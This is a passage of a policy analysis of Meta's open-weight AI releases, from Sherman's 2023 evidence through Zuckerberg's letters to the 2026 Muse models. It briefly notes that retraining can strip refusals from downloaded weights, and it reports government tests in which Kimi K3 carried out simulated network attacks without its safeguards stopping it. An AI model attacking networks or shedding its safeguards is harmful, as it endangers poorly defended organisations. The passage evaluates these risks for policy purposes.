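For an open release, Meta also has to assume an adversary who can retrain the model. This is the most important provision for Sherman's argument, because people can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, and filters on Meta's computers don't come with the download. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about the risk of open weights. If Meta applies its own rule strictly, it can hardly publish a model that was high risk before safeguards, unless it finds a protection that survives retraining. Muse Spark 1.1 may be such a model, since Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out a high rating in either the biological and chemical domain or the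 cyber domain before safeguards.

Outsiders can now test part of the limit. They can check a claim that a model solves fewer than 75% of certain puzzles, but they can check it best once they have the weights, when it is too late to stop the release. Other parts depend on Meta's judgement. Meta has no fixed set of tests, describes many of its thresholds as examples and leaves the decision to its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk. It promises to publish its results and reasons with each frontier release, which is much more than Sherman could offer the peers in 2023.

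### Are the extreme risks remote?

Sherman's confidence in release rests partly on his view that the worst dangers are not imminent. In 2023 he said that "sci-fi-style superintelligence" was by most accounts "pretty far away", though companies had to think about it. When Lord Rook asked him about human extinction in 2026, he replied that such risks were extreme but "also remote", and that companies should attend to more immediate harms as well. He expected AI to improve step by step, which would leave time to evaluate each advance and build safeguards.

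Tests of existing models can't settle how likely extinction is, but they are more relevant to the misuse Larter described, which doesn't require superintelligence. The relevant capabilities have improved quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task typically requiring more than ten years' human experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

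Open-weight models are following closely behind closed ones. In July 2026 the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before its planned open-weight release. CAISI, the American institute, reported, however, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

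Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small and poorly defended businesses on its own once someone had given it access to a network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success wouldn't meet Meta's example of a high-risk result. Releasing a model with this ability is still a serious matter because anyone can copy its weights.

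Hedlin cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon do. That supports Sherman's view that there is time to prepare, although half a year is short for the hospitals and small firms that would have to improve their defences. The short gap also limits what Meta could achieve by withholding Llama's weights, since another developer may soon release a similar model.

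## Zuckerberg's 2024 letter and Meta's later releases

Eight months after Sherman's evidence to the Lords, Mark Zuckerberg made his own case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He argued more boldly than Sherman had and was more candid about what Meta stood to gain.

### The letter's arguments

Zuckerberg began with Linux, the free operating system. In the early days of high-performance computing, large companies each developed their own closed version of Unix. Linux attracted developers because they could change it and it cost less, and it later became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

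That prediction failed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a middling reaction to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. The comparison with Linux is also flawed because programmers at many competing companies write Linux and no single company can end it, whereas Llama depends on Meta for every new version.

Zuckerberg told developers that open weights would give them control of their models and data, without a supplier who could change the model, the terms or the price. He also said that running Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines cost about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o. These are good reasons for developers to want open weights, but they don't explain why Meta should pay to produce them.

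Zuckerberg's explanation drew on Meta's experience of running its apps on iPhones. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had stopped Meta from building services it wanted to offer, and he did not want to depend on a rival again if a closed model became the main platform for AI. Meta could have avoided that by keeping its own model private, but he thought Llama would fall behind unless other companies built tools, chips and cheaper methods around it, which they would do only if they could have the model.

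Zuckerberg also had to explain how Meta could afford to give Llama away. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so a free equivalent takes customers from them. Meta earns its money from advertising, and he wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue or its ability to pay for research. He also expected AI to stay so competitive that Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving away any one model. Both claims were about Meta's position in 2024, and either could stop being true.

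Zuckerberg separated the safety risks into unintended and intended harm. He counted bad health advice from a model as unintended harm, along with most science fiction catastrophes. He argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them. Intended harm comes from someone who uses a model to attack others. He argued that large institutions with more computing power can keep small attackers in check, as Meta's AI systems do on its social networks.

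The social network example does not apply well to other kinds of attack. Meta owns its networks, so it can monitor them and delete an attacker's account. A small hospital has no such control over people trying to break into its computers. Greater computing power is also little defence against a disease that has already spread.

### What Sherman had said first

Sherman had told the peers in November 2023, before Zuckerberg's letter, that release widens access and brings in outside improvements and scrutiny, and he too had pointed to the record of open source software. Zuckerberg had given faster innovation and outside scrutiny as reasons for openness even earlier, when he announced Llama 2 in July 2023.

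Zuckerberg made the arguments about Apple, revenue and China, and also said that large institutions can check small attackers. Sherman's case did not rely on any of these points. He admitted that Meta benefited from releasing the weights, but he described how in milder terms.

Sherman discussed licensing, assessment and the duties of deployers in more detail than Zuckerberg did. He also made clear that Meta might withhold a model, whereas Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI and did not mention any model it had held back.

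Their different audiences probably explain much of this. The peers had asked Sherman about licensing and recall, while Zuckerberg was writing partly for developers deciding whether to build on Llama, who would have been put off by a reminder that Meta might not release the next model. Someone who had read only the letter had more reason to be surprised by what Meta did next than someone who had also read Sherman's answers.

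### Competition with China

Some Americans wanted to keep models closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg replied that this would not work, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and most technology companies were far from able to prevent it. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a large thumb drive. He thought closing models would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without.

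Zuckerberg's argument assumes poor security, but a developer can improve its security, and Owen Larter's proposed licence would have required protection against theft. Open release also guarantees that China gets the model. Zuckerberg's conclusion therefore holds only if theft is very likely or the benefits to America and its allies are large.

Meta had argued for those benefits in its March 2024 comments to the NTIA, which give the company's view, not Sherman's. Meta wrote that if developers around the world built on American models, the United States could "embed our innovation and values" in AI. It said restrictions on release would leave a vacuum for other countries to fill, and compared them to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later withdrew.

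Other countries did make up for the shortage of American open-weight models, which American companies had helped to create. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that without two American models announced that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg was still criticising American "restrictions" in August 2026, saying they benefited foreign labs. Yet Meta had turned to a closed model in late 2025 to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent, *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026).

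Meta's claim that an American model could become the standard has better support. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out earlier.

### Sherman in 2024 and 2025

Two sources from 2025 show what Sherman discussed publicly after the letter, but neither includes any comment from him on the letter itself. In his May interview with Tews, he extended the access argument from cost to expertise, saying that "we're not education experts" and that Meta could never have built some of the things outsiders had made with Llama. One developer in India was using it to teach language and literacy through WhatsApp. Another had a grant from Meta to help people navigate government services.

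The literacy course, like the Instagram shop, is a weaker reason for releasing the weights, because a teacher could build one on a closed model if the API was cheap enough. Sherman spoke weeks after Llama 4's release, but in the published transcript he talked only about Llama in general and did not mention China.

The other source is *Doing it Right*, the organiser's summary of a North Capital Forum session with Sherman. According to the summary, the session would cover Llama in Mexico, countries' control over their own technology and data, and voluntary, industry-led standards for governance and safety. Because the summary is written in the future tense, it shows what the organiser planned to cover, not what Sherman said. If he did recommend voluntary standards, his position had changed since 2023, when he accepted that the law could require developers to assess their models.

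The theme of national control is also in tension with Meta's earlier comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, that spreading American values was one of the benefits of open release. A Mexican ministry that runs Llama on its own servers still depends on an American company for the next version.

### From Llama to Muse

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a statement on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant extremely capable AI that works for individuals. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (reprinted in MacDailyNews, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025), Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less.

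Asked about it on an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said Meta's thinking had not "particularly changed", because it had always released some models and kept others, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. He added that some models were becoming too large for most people to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors, a concern he had played down a year earlier.

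Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that Meta open-sources its models. That was true of Llama, which people could still download. But Meta had not published an open-weight successor to Llama 4 in ten months and was working on a closed flagship model, Muse Spark, which it released six weeks after the hearing. Sherman may not have known the terms of that release in February, but his remark gave the committee an outdated picture of how Meta was handling its most advanced models.

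Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* is dated 8 April 2026, the day after the company replaced its frontier framework. Meta used Muse Spark in its own assistant and offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) called this more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could buy. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
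|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public weights, Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own products and a private API preview |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta Model API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code and the API |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public weights, Muse Model License |
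| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Paid API |

Muse Glimmer is a small model with 30 billion weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta got it below 20, partly through quantisation, the method that had put the first LLaMA on a laptop. Meta trained Glimmer on data generated by its larger Muse Spark models, which it kept closed. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open source licence, is much freer than any Llama licence because it has no limit on a user's size and no list of forbidden uses.

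Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion weights, but it uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Lambert places it behind the best Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta had already launched a newer Spark model and the stronger Muse Wonder when it published these weights.

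The licence is also stricter than Glimmer's. According to Lambert, a company that uses the model in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month. This threshold affects many medium-sized companies, while Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large ones. Small developers of the kind Sherman described can still use the model for free if they display "Built with Muse" and follow a list of permitted uses. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

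Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release after additional safety training. It did not say in the announcement whether that training would survive an attempt to remove it. Sherman had told the peers that assessment before release was the main safeguard. Meta assessed the model and published results in its model card, but it released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

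### The August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg published a second long defence of openness, *The Future is for Everyone*, alongside Muse Glimmer. He argues that the greatest danger is a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. His 2024 letter made a similar argument about large and small attackers, but the essay applies it to AI companies and governments too.

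Most of what Zuckerberg promises in the essay doesn't require open weights. He wants everyone to have a personal agent, and says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Meta can do all of this with a closed model on its own computers. More people would use AI, but Meta would still decide what the model does and who may use it. Only the open releases reduce that control, and Meta had kept its strongest models out of them.

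Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which the House chairmen later faulted Chinese developers for using. He wrote that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Two months later, Meta applied its licence conditions to the outputs of Muse Spark Open as well, and Lambert found it legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on those outputs.

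The weakness in Sherman's 2023 position was that Meta alone decided what was safe to release, and one promise in the essay concerns this. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. This adds a check on the executives who decide, but not an outside one, because shareholders elect the board and Zuckerberg controls most of their votes.

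Critics suspected a commercial motive. One told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, even if those systems were fully open source. The technology writer M. G. Siegler thought Meta would have said much less about openness if it had been in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been pulling far ahead in the market.

### Case-by-case release or commercial policy

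Meta can fairly say that it never promised to release everything. Sherman described a continuum of release in 2023, and in March 2024 Meta told the NTIA that it decided "on a case-by-case basis" and that publishing an expensive model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". A company spokesperson said again in 2025 that Meta expected to train both open and closed models, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*. Meta's 2026 releases fit this description. It kept Muse Spark closed at first, then gave a later version more safety training and published it.

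The commercial explanation accounts for more of the details. A Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review reported that Meta had begun to favour proprietary models it could charge for. That shift removes one of the letter's premises, because a company that sells access to its models loses revenue when it gives away an equivalent. The Next Web (2026) likewise attributed Muse Spark's closed release to Meta's wish to keep its technical advances from rivals while it caught up.

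Muse Ember is the best test, since safety is unlikely to explain why Meta offers it through an API. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark Open, whose weights were already public, is more capable. Lambert ranks it above a Mistral model that scored 38. If Meta considered the stronger model safe to publish, it can hardly have withheld the weaker one's weights for safety reasons. Meta may still publish Ember's weights later, as it did for Muse Spark, but it chose to sell the model first.

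Ember also shows that a closed model can provide much of the access Sherman argued for. Meta charges 10 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and 50 cents per million it writes. At those prices, the Instagram shopkeeper he described to the peers could answer a thousand customers for about 30 cents, if each question and each reply ran to 500 tokens.

The two readings are compatible, since a company can decide case by case and let commercial interest settle most of the cases. Sherman said nothing to exclude this, because he never gave a rule for when Meta should release a model. But his arguments for release still count against keeping models closed. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and withheld those of Muse Wonder, the more capable model. If outside scrutiny makes a model safer, that scrutiny matters more for Wonder, because a flaw in a more capable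 model can do more damage.
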